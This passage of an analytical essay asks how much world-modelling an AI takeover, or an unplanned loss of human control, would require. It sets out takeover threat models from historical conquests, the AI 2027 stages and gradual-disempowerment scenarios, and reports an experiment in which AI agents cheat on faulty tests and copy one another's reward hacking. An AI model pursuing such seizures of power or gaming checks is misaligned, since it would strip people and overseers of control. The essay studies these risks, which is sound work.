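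Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In tests of persuasion, people often have little to lose by complying. In one test they discuss, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. Such a test is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade a general to commit treason.

They also doubt that an AI could learn what it needs by experiment. New knowledge about societies often comes from experiments on people and organisations, which societies will not let AI developers run on a large scale. An AI cannot practise a change of government the way it can practise chess, by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours.

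*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that events have already refuted the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. Even if the predictions are right, they rule out less than they seem to, because irreducible error limits the defenders' forecasts as much as the AI's, and an AI may not need to persuade people to act against their interests if it can offer them something they want. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although the behaviour of armies could decide whether a takeover succeeds.

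The argument from chaos also has much less force against an AI that corrects its course every few weeks, as experienced politicians do.

### What the Spanish conquests suggest

The best-known argument that a takeover doesn't require an accurate model of the whole world comes from history. Daniel Kokotajlo made it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew very little about it, and two years later he ruled its capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

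Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a large region, even if it starts with little information and its members fight among themselves. An AI might likewise only need to learn quickly and be somewhat better than its opponents.

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico had a model of how societies work. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have succeeded, although they would have known the country far better. He thinks the Spaniards' advantage was experience of earlier conquests, such as that of the Canary Islands. They had a fair idea of how a court reacts when someone seizes its ruler, and of how subject peoples feel about paying tribute. In AI terms, they began with a coarse global model and filled in the details as they went.

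Local people supplied many of those details. In the follow-up discussion, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo puts native allies at 98 percent of Cortés's army. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule, and rival peoples sought outside help against one another. After the conquest, the Spaniards kept existing systems of tribute and labour and governed through local elites, whose languages few Spaniards spoke at first. The winning coalition understood Mexican politics well, even if Cortés did not. An AI could draw on human allies in the same way, but only if some faction thought an alliance was worth the risk.

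The role of disease is disputed. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo's article, argued that smallpox and other diseases from Europe and Africa were the main cause of the conquests. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years, and said it killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war. Kokotajlo answered that even a tenth of the population would have hugely outnumbered the Spaniards, that Cortés had already captured the Aztec emperor and found allies when smallpox struck, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He wrote down what he expected to learn from further reading and published it in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. After reading three long histories, he withdrew his earlier concession that such conquests might require a time of chaos.

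His point about numbers does not settle whether disease was decisive, because a disease that kills commanders and heirs destroys agreement about whom to obey as well as shrinking the army. Pizarro benefited from that breakdown, but he had not planned the epidemic and could not have predicted it. If disease was decisive in Peru, the conquest shows that luck can substitute for foresight, which is little help to an AI trying to make sure of success before it starts.

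The technology gap may also have been wider than Kokotajlo assumed. A military historian quoted in the same discussion says Native American armies were thousands of years behind the farming societies of Europe and Asia in military technology, mainly because they lacked horses, steel and dense formations of disciplined infantry. This problem doesn't apply to Afonso, whose opponents had gunpowder and cannons, but he had better warships and set out to hold ports, not to govern the lands behind them.

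Another difference, which failed expeditions show, is how much the famous successes depended on what the explorers happened to meet. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded a colony in what is now the south-eastern United States in 1526, but within months he had died and the colony had been abandoned. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, sailed for Florida in 1527 with about 600 people, and only four survivors reached Mexico City, in 1536. Even on Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada's successful march into the Colombian Andes, about four-fifths of his companions died. Kokotajlo guesses that half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered around the Americas and starved. He does not count these as defeats by an empire, since they found none.

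The failures did Spain little harm, so others could keep trying. The Aztecs and Incas did not learn from each other's experience, so thirteen years after Cortés captured one emperor, Pizarro could surprise another in much the same way. A government today would hear within hours of an attempted takeover in another country. AIs might still get many tries if they acted separately in many places, but each failure would make the next attempt harder.

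### Numbers, speed and levers of power

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He assumes that training the first AI to match people at intellectual work takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers.

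The figure depends heavily on the ratio between the two amounts of computation. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation to do useful work, the same computers could run only 3 million copies.

Running many copies of an AI is also a limited substitute for foresight. A million copies can read a million reports at once, but they can't make an election happen sooner or find out today whether a general will still be loyal next year. Copies of one model tend to share its false beliefs, too. Speed helps more, because an AI that notices the first signs of a strike and responds within minutes has less need to predict it a month ahead.

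Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs coordinate with one another against people, including AIs that people are relying on for help. Barak and Edelman assume that people's AI tools keep working for them. The two arguments disagree more about whose side most of the AIs would be on than about how well AI can plan. If hundreds of millions of copies help the defenders, the defenders have the numerical advantage that Karnofsky describes. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario written with help from the team behind *AI 2027*, the AIs compete with one another instead of forming one bloc.

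A group of AIs could also divide up the knowledge. One might understand a finance ministry, another a railway, and another an army's supply system, and none would need a model of the whole state. Governments already work this way, since no official understands everything the state does. The difficulty is that institutions affect one another. Twenty institutions form 190 pairs, and a concession that calms the railway workers may anger the army. Ordinary governments have laws, budgets and habits of obedience that settle most such conflicts. The AIs would have to preserve those habits or replace them, and either would require combining their local models into something close to a global one.

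An AI might avoid much of this work by capturing the few positions from which a society is run. The Bolsheviks did something similar in October 1917, when they took over telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings in Petrograd. They needed to know one city well, and rival parties failed to organise a response in time. But they then had to fight a civil war for several years to keep power.

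The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that such positions may give little power if people do not obey. The plotters included the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the interior minister. They knew the Soviet state from the inside and commanded its armed forces, at least on paper. Large crowds gathered in Moscow, troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

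Pizarro had the same problem with the rulers he installed. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The rebellion failed to retake the capital, but the Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### Whether local successes add up

Kokotajlo describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process of getting people to obey. The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next. People switch sides partly because they expect others to, so looking likely to win makes someone more likely to win. On this view, the conqueror does not need a plan for the whole country at the start. Cortés ruled through the captive emperor for months, which gave him time to learn who resented the Aztecs and why.

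A standard calculation from probability theory, known as the gambler's ruin, shows how far small advantages can go. Suppose that a faction starts with 1 unit of power and needs 100. In each contest it wins or loses one unit, and it is finished if it reaches zero. Its chance of reaching N units is

(1 − r) / (1 − rᴺ)

where r is its chance of losing a contest divided by its chance of winning. With even odds in every contest, its chance of reaching 100 is 1 percent. If it wins 60 percent of contests, r is 2/3 and the chance rises to 33 percent. It would be almost the same if the target were 1,000 units. A modest and lasting advantage is therefore enough to give a very small faction a real chance, even if it never looks beyond the next contest.

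The advantage has to last, though. Suppose the faction wins 60 percent of contests until it has 10 units. Its opponents then notice and unite, which cuts its chance of winning each later contest to 40 percent. Its chance of reaching 100 units is now below one in a trillion. The faction won its early contests against divided opponents, so those wins gave no information about how it would do against united ones.

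Local successes are thus likely to add up if they leave the AI with an advantage over opponents who know what it is doing. Money, computing power and loyal allies could help it keep that advantage, as could opponents who distrust one another too much to unite. Successes that depended on surprise would not help it do so. The dispute over whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet centered on a similar difference between breaking in and keeping control.

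Early gains give the AI time, which is most useful if it learns faster than its opponents. It will probably learn faster about computers and markets, but this is less clear for politics, because both sides have to wait for the same events.

### The demands of *AI 2027*, stage by stage

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, is a detailed story of how AI might develop by the end of 2027. An invented company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI agents and keeps its best models for internal use. By the middle of 2027, Agent-2 and Agent-3 have automated most of its research and made progress ten times as fast, which leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Meanwhile, states compete in an arms race, efforts to keep the systems aligned with human intentions become less reliable, and a misaligned superintelligence eventually emerges.

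Co-author Eli Lifland says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific ones are useful even if any particular one is unlikely. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Readers can therefore doubt many of the details and still use the stages to see what each would require. The ratings below are judgements about those stages, and the last column covers what a misaligned superintelligence would have to do to take over.

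| | Agents speed up research | Agent-4 becomes a superhuman researcher | States enter an arms race | A superintelligence takes lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Computers and AI experiments | The same, plus the company's staff if its goals differ from theirs | None needed to start the race, several governments to steer it | Governments, armed forces, companies and the public, and how they affect one another |
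| Accuracy | High for experiments | High for research, rough for staff | Poor predictions by leaders may make the race worse | Rough on most matters, high for organised resistance |
| Horizon | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months | None for the race itself, months to steer it | Years, with corrections along the way |
| Feedback | Fast and measurable | Fast for research, slower for people's trust | Slow, since rivals keep secrets | Mixed, since people may hide disloyalty |
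| Retries | Plentiful | Plentiful in research, few if staff stop trusting it | Few in a crisis | Very few |
| Opposition | Almost none inside the company | Staff who doubt the system | Rival states | Potentially most of humanity |
| Who supplies the knowledge | The AI and the company's researchers | Mostly the AI | Political leaders and their advisers | The AI and any human allies |

The AI needs only a narrow model of the world while it does research. It needs a slightly broader one at Agent-4, because a system whose goals differed from its makers' would depend on how they judged it. The large increase comes between the arms race and lasting control. The arms race requires no foresight from the AI, because human leaders can start one out of fear of falling behind. It could even make the later steps easier by giving leaders a reason to hand their AI systems more authority. But to control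 whole states, the AI must predict the actions of people who are no longer cooperating, which no earlier stage required.

The story deals with this difficulty mainly by having the AI become superintelligent first. A system that does research ten or a hundred times as fast as people might also build a far better model of society. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about experiments fully applies here. AI research runs on computers, where an experiment can finish overnight, but the best way to test a theory about how a parliament or an army behaves under a new ruler is to try it. A superintelligence could learn a lot from historical records and from the conversations people already have with AI systems. Readers who find the last step plausible and those who don't disagree mostly about whether that would be enough.

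### What each side should expect to see

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. So it is useful to ask how the two sides of the takeover debate would differ in what they expect to happen.

If takeover requires a broad and accurate model, AI should keep improving at tasks with quick results and improve much less at forecasting politics a year or more ahead. Organisations run by AI should do no better over several years than those run by people with AI advisers. Attempts to gain power should start well but fail once people respond, and they should keep failing this way even as the AIs behind them get better at hacking or making money.

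If a takeover doesn't require an accurate model of the whole world, we would expect AI systems to succeed in unfamiliar institutions after a short period of learning, even if they can't forecast much. We would also expect people who use AI to win political or commercial struggles by reacting faster rather than by predicting further ahead. Some attempts to gain power would succeed even after opponents had noticed them, and attempts would get further as AIs became more numerous and people relied on them more.

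A run of small, failed attempts would fit both a world in which takeover is nearly impossible and one in which it will eventually succeed. In the gambler's ruin example, a faction that wins 60 percent of its contests still fails two times out of three, and about 99 percent of those failures come before it has reached 10 units. Better evidence would come from how far the attempts got after someone noticed them, and from whether institutions then became harder to attack.

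An absence of failed takeover attempts would be just as ambiguous. AIs might have no wish to take over, might know they would lose, or might be waiting for a better chance. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents that do not stop people from using AI, followed by a sudden change if the AIs see an opportunity to act together. He compares this to revolutions, in which people mostly wait until they think they can win rather than make isolated, hopeless attacks. An AI needs a fairly good estimate of its chances to wait like this, so AIs with poor models of the world are the most likely to try too soon and give an early warning.

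## Loss of human control that nobody plans

People could lose control without any AI trying to take it, in which case there would be no failed takeover attempt to warn them. In such scenarios, many AI systems each pursue a narrow, measurable aim, and people hand decisions to them because they benefit from doing so. No system needs a model of society, or even one that includes the other systems. Yet the result could be as far-reaching as a takeover, leaving people without any real say in where society is going.

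### Aims that can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tells two stories about how AI could go wrong. Nobody seizes influence in the first, which he calls "You get what you measure". In the second, systems that seek influence eventually seize it.

Christiano's first story is based on his expectation that machine learning will make people much better at tasks with quick feedback than at tasks without it. For example, a system can persuade a voter named Bob to choose Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. But to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, the system has to understand the question, because no quick result shows whether its help was any good.

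Reported crime can fall even when actual crime doesn't. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall from 500 to 450. If the police instead make reporting so tedious that victims report only 40 percent, reports fall to 400, but there are still 1,000 burglaries. A system that tries both and keeps whichever lowers reports more will make reporting tedious, even if it doesn't understand burglary or intend to deceive anyone.

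Christiano expects the same to happen to company profits, investors' wealth on paper and laws that appear to solve problems. For a while, people would notice the flaws and choose better measures. But as the systems grew more complex, the flaws would become too hard for people to find, so they would automate that job too, and the new system would also need a measurable target. He doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people really would be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

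The story includes a great deal of manipulation, but a system can learn much of it by trial and error, without a good model of people. The pricing algorithms learned to punish undercutting with no representation of a rival. A system could similarly learn which reports keep its owners satisfied without any theory of why those reports satisfy them.

### The production web

Christiano's story explains why people might not see the problem, but competition could keep the process going even if they did. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that continue regardless of who carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

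In his main story, the production web, software companies sell a tool that helps managers run their firms, and it turns out to do most of the managers' work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster, and within a few years they can mine, build and manufacture without human workers. Goods become very cheap. Regulators struggle to follow what the firms are doing, and lawyers find it hard to show harm when consumers are doing so well. By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

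Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and those countries' economies boom. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever firm, bank or country automates next. Replacing one AI system with a better-behaved one would not be enough, so Critch wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

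The slow versions require little foresight from any firm until the last stage, when people try to shut the firms down. Critch describes the firms' facilities as "well-defended", and defending them against a determined public requires some ability to predict what that public will do. People's dependence on the firms might make such a defence unnecessary. A faster version requires much more foresight, because its automated organisations learn within about 90 days to predict human institutions very reliably, and they release news selectively to win business. So speeding up the same kind of story can make it require a global model instead of only local ones.

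### Purchasing, pricing and hiring

In a hypothetical example of how the early steps could work, a supermarket chain lets an AI system do its purchasing to lower the cost of stock. The system favours suppliers whose own software can answer an offer within a second. Costs fall, most of the chain's human buyers leave, and several farms that used to negotiate by phone lose their contracts.

A year later the chain hands over pricing, because orders now change hundreds of times a day and staff can't reprice goods that quickly. Then it hands over hiring. The hiring system is optimized for high profit per employee, and in its records, shops earn less when their managers override the software's prices. It therefore selects applicants who resemble the managers who never overrode them. This keeps out critics of the software, though nobody asked for that and the system doesn't represent what a critic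 is.

Each decision made sense, and the owners could have reversed any of them at the time. Now suppose they want to buy from local farms again. The buyers who knew the farms have gone, some of the farms have closed, the pricing system relies on orders that change by the hour, and the shop managers were chosen because they left the software alone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The chain's owners still have every legal right they started with, but they have lost most of the practical means of replacing the systems.

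Competition spreads the arrangement to other chains. If chains that delegate start with a tenth of the market and grow 20 percent a year faster than the rest, they will have half of it after 12 years and nine-tenths after 24. This would happen even if every owner who refused to delegate kept refusing.

### Economy, culture and state

Customers of one automated supermarket chain can shop elsewhere, and the buyers it replaced can still vote, so its automation is not a catastrophe. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and in a conference version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, that these protections could fail too. They start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people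 leverage even over leaders who don't care about them.

AI systems that do most work better and more cheaply than people would take away the leverage people get from their labour. People would lose wages and their say in what firms produce. Chin's flowchart for gradual loss of control follows this scenario and ends with people unable to afford basic necessities. Chin rates the risk as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen after AI is already in use.

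In culture, AI systems would produce much of what people read and watch, and would keep many people company every day. Ideas that hold attention would spread whether or not they were good for anyone. One of them might be the idea that people should hand more decisions to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. It might still be effective, but it would no longer depend on public participation.

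Each change weakens a check that might have limited the others. Workers who lose their jobs would normally vote for a share of the profits, but their votes count for less in a state that doesn't need them. Organising is also harder if AI systems shape what workers hear from one another. Kulveit and colleagues add that people need a lot of resources to flourish, so a permanent loss of influence over resources could end in extinction. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

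States that live on oil income offer a partial test of whether a government stays responsive to its citizens when its income no longer depends on their labour. Many of these states are autocracies that tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway, however, earned a lot from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. The test is only partial because even Norway still needs its citizens to run the country.

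### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

There is little experimental evidence on how bad habits spread when AI systems work together, and none of it comes from a whole society. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, with about 20,000 agents overall. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that simply returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

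When agents running the main model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that could see only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was designed to always cheat, and another 64 were always honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Neighbours' behaviour was not randomly assigned, so the experiments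 that changed only the shared record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

A habit spread through 256 agents although each agent could see very little, and none had a model of the network or aimed to spread the habit. That limited view is the important detail for scenarios that nobody plans. A company that had tested the agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat together.

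Society differs from these networks in several ways. Cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test, whereas honest work often succeeds in ordinary business. The networks used a single model, and another, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, no owner stood to lose money from bad code. The agents also stopped cheating when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rules. The experiments are therefore evidence that harm can spread without a plan, but not that it becomes permanent.

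They also suggest that the timing of a correction matters. In one experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated despite an honest agent's warning when the cheat they saw had no label. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the warning.

### Would the owners notice?

These scenarios are weakest at explaining why the loss of control would be permanent. A supermarket chain that stocks food nobody wants will lose money, and its owners will look for the reason. Companies introduce AI over years, so a harmful system should lead to complaints, lawsuits and new laws before its successors are in place everywhere. The systems also have different aims, so an AI that works for a newspaper can gain readers by exposing one that pollutes a river. Critics conclude that separate errors should partly cancel out, and that a permanent loss of control needs some added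 cause, such as a planner that blocks corrections or people failing to coordinate.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have reinterpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. Jedlička finds this only partly reassuring, because the reaction to AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

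The British monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power. Tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, though he has no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. But the monarchs noticed what they were losing. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Their history is evidence against the idea that power is lost without anyone noticing, but it also suggests that noticing the loss isn't enough to prevent it.

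Whether corrections keep up depends on what happens to people's ability to make them. Let x be the share of important decisions that people have handed over. Suppose that each year they hand over 10 percent of the decisions they still control. They also take some back, which requires both expertise and political influence, and each of these shrinks in proportion as x grows. If people would take back 50 percent a year with both at full strength, the two flows balance when

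0.1 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × (1 − x)² × x

Delegation has balance points at about 28 percent and 72 percent, and another at 100 percent, where people have handed over everything. Starting from nothing, it rises to 28 percent and stays there, as the critics expect. But if an emergency such as a war pushed it above 72 percent, people would be too weak to take back decisions as fast as they gave them up, and delegation would continue towards 100 percent. The same would happen without an emergency if people handed over more than 12.5 percent a year, because the two lower balance points would no longer exist. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that loss of control can become permanent without anyone planning it, and that a long period of stability is weak evidence of safety if the pace of adoption is rising.

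Coordination can fail even when everyone sees the danger. Imagine 100 firms, each of which gains $3 million by delegating but does $5 million of long-term damage, spread evenly over all 100. A firm that delegates bears only $50,000 of the damage it does, so delegating is its better choice whatever the others do. If all of them delegate, each gains $3 million but loses $5 million. Perfect foresight would not change any single firm's choice, although it might lead all of them to ask for a law. *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes a similar world. Most of society knows that something terrible could happen, every company and government acts understandably given its incentives, and each blames another for the race. The story ends in a sudden disaster rather than a slow decline.

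Some critics answer that owners could ask honest AI advisers where things were heading and what to do about it, and that governments could use such systems to negotiate and enforce agreements. That would help a great deal if people listened, but leaders have often ignored good advice that required sacrifices. Critics also doubt that everyone would lose control. Shareholders and heads of state who control capable, obedient systems have strong reasons to keep that control, so it may be more likely that a few people end up with far too much power. Most of humanity would still be disempowered, but some humans would be able to reverse the situation.

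The critics are probably right that bad measurements alone would not cause a permanent loss of control. But the additional cause they ask for could be an ordinary failure of coordination, which does not require any system to have a global model. Countries have failed for decades to agree on problems they understand fairly well, such as overfishing.

### Whose ignorance matters

An AI that understands society poorly may fail at a deliberate takeover, but its poor understanding gives no protection against a loss of control that nobody plans. Preventing that depends on whether people and governments understand the process well enough to notice it and stop it.

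People trying to prevent this loss of control would need a broad model of the world. A supermarket's owners know their costs, a labour ministry knows how many people have jobs, and a media regulator knows what people watch, but none of these figures shows whether people could still take back the decisions they have delegated. Judging that requires predicting how lost wages will affect elections, how elections will affect the rules for AI companies, and whether enough people will still know how to do the work. Grey and Segerie (2025) add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that harm of this kind spreads responsibility across so many parties that ordinary ways of holding someone accountable work poorly.

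A coarse model might be enough, just as a bank regulator can foresee a run without knowing which depositors will withdraw their money. Governments could also reduce how much they need to predict by preserving their ability to notice mistakes and try again. For instance, they could require firms to run an important function without AI for a week each year, which would reveal lost expertise while there was still time to rebuild it. More accurate AI could help with the forecasting, so better world models might reduce this danger, provided that people act on what they learn.

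The profile below therefore gives separate ratings for the demands on the AI systems that together remove human influence and the demands on the people who would have to prevent this.

| | AI systems in an unplanned loss of control | People trying to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One task and the figure that measures it | Economy, culture and state, and how they affect one another |
| Accuracy | High for the task, none needed for society | Rough on most matters, high for when delegation becomes hard to reverse |
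| Horizon | Hours to months | Years to decades |
| Feedback | Fast, but only about the measured figure | Slow, and misleading if the figures improve as influence shrinks |
| Retries | Plentiful | Plentiful at first, fewer as expertise and influence disappear |
| Opposition | Owners, voters and regulators, if they notice and can coordinate | Firms and states that gain from delegating |
| Who supplies the knowledge | Nobody needs to understand the whole process | Officials, researchers and journalists, perhaps with AI advisers |

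## Comparing what a scenario demands with what current AI systems can predict

An analyst has to use tests of other abilities to estimate whether an AI could govern a country, because nobody can check this the way a supermarket can check its purchasing system against sales figures every day.

The demand profile helps the analyst choose those tests. The analyst looks for a test that resembles the hardest step of the scenario in breadth, feedback, retries and opposition, and notes its date and the models tested. The analyst then asks whether each remaining difference makes the test easier or harder than the real step. For an attack on one firm's payment service, AISI's simulated networks are a fairly close match, and the main difference is that no security team defended them. No test closely matches holding on to a national government, so the analyst has to combine tests that each cover part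 of the demand.

### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI progress covers tasks with quick feedback. In March 2025, researchers at METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed rating a model by its 50 percent time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define this as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

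METR's time horizon is different from the horizon in a demand profile, which is how many steps ahead a plan must be right before anyone can check it. A programmer who spends 27 hours on a task runs the code hundreds of times. An AI can do the same, so it may never have to be right more than a few minutes ahead. A long time horizon shows that a system can pursue a goal, notice its mistakes and recover from them on tasks that would take a person days. That is worrying for scenarios with fast feedback, but it is weak evidence that the system can predict far ahead.

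The figure also refers to succeeding half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to convert it to other success rates, which is to assume that a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. The chance of completing a task of t hours is then

P = 2^(−t/27)

On that assumption, a model with a 27-hour time horizon completes tasks of about 9 hours 80 percent of the time and tasks of about 23 minutes 99 percent of the time. It would complete a 160-hour task, a month of full-time work, less than 2 percent of the time. Real failures may not follow this curve, and a plan that allows retries would do better. A plan that cannot survive a single failure would need a model whose time horizon is far longer than the plan.

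The 27-hour figure is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for uncertainty in how long people need for each task hardly changed the doubling time. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62.

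Successive doublings of task length may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

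Even a METR researcher has found the figure hard to predict. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Cotra guessed in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the January guess was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to that guess, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

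### Work that no program can mark

AI companies train models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress on these problems may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not be general.

METR's November tests included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff decided whether they would use them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving on these tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that METR rated Claude Opus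 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

Records of everyday use give lower figures than METR's tests. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports OpenAI's data on its own researchers' use of AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents finished 46 percent of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours. By this measure, they complete half of the tasks that take a person roughly three hours, which is about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

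The gap is wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the real task lengths were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, or about 9 and 6 hours. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI ability instead of testing the same models on METR's tasks, so they could be wrong. Some of the tasks that employees delegated may also have been impossible, and failures on those tasks would show little about the agent's ability.

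Epoch AI tested six models on work its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that led Epoch's general index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The Remote Labor Index shows faster progress. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025 with 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as product videos, architectural drawings and small games. People compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

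A freelance project requires a slightly broader world model than a programming task with an automatic check, because the agent has to anticipate what an unfamiliar client will accept. The project still ends when the client receives the files. The client has no reason to resist the agent, and if the project is a product video, nobody measures whether it sold any products.

### Forecasting world events

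Forecasting tournaments are the closest thing to a test of breadth, since their questions range from elections and wars to share prices. Most tournaments use a version of the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

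ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in late 2025 the best model in its sample scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

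AI caught up slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from records such as economic statistics, and these suit AI because they reward looking up a lot of data. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, so they test judgement more. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the median superforecast on market questions.

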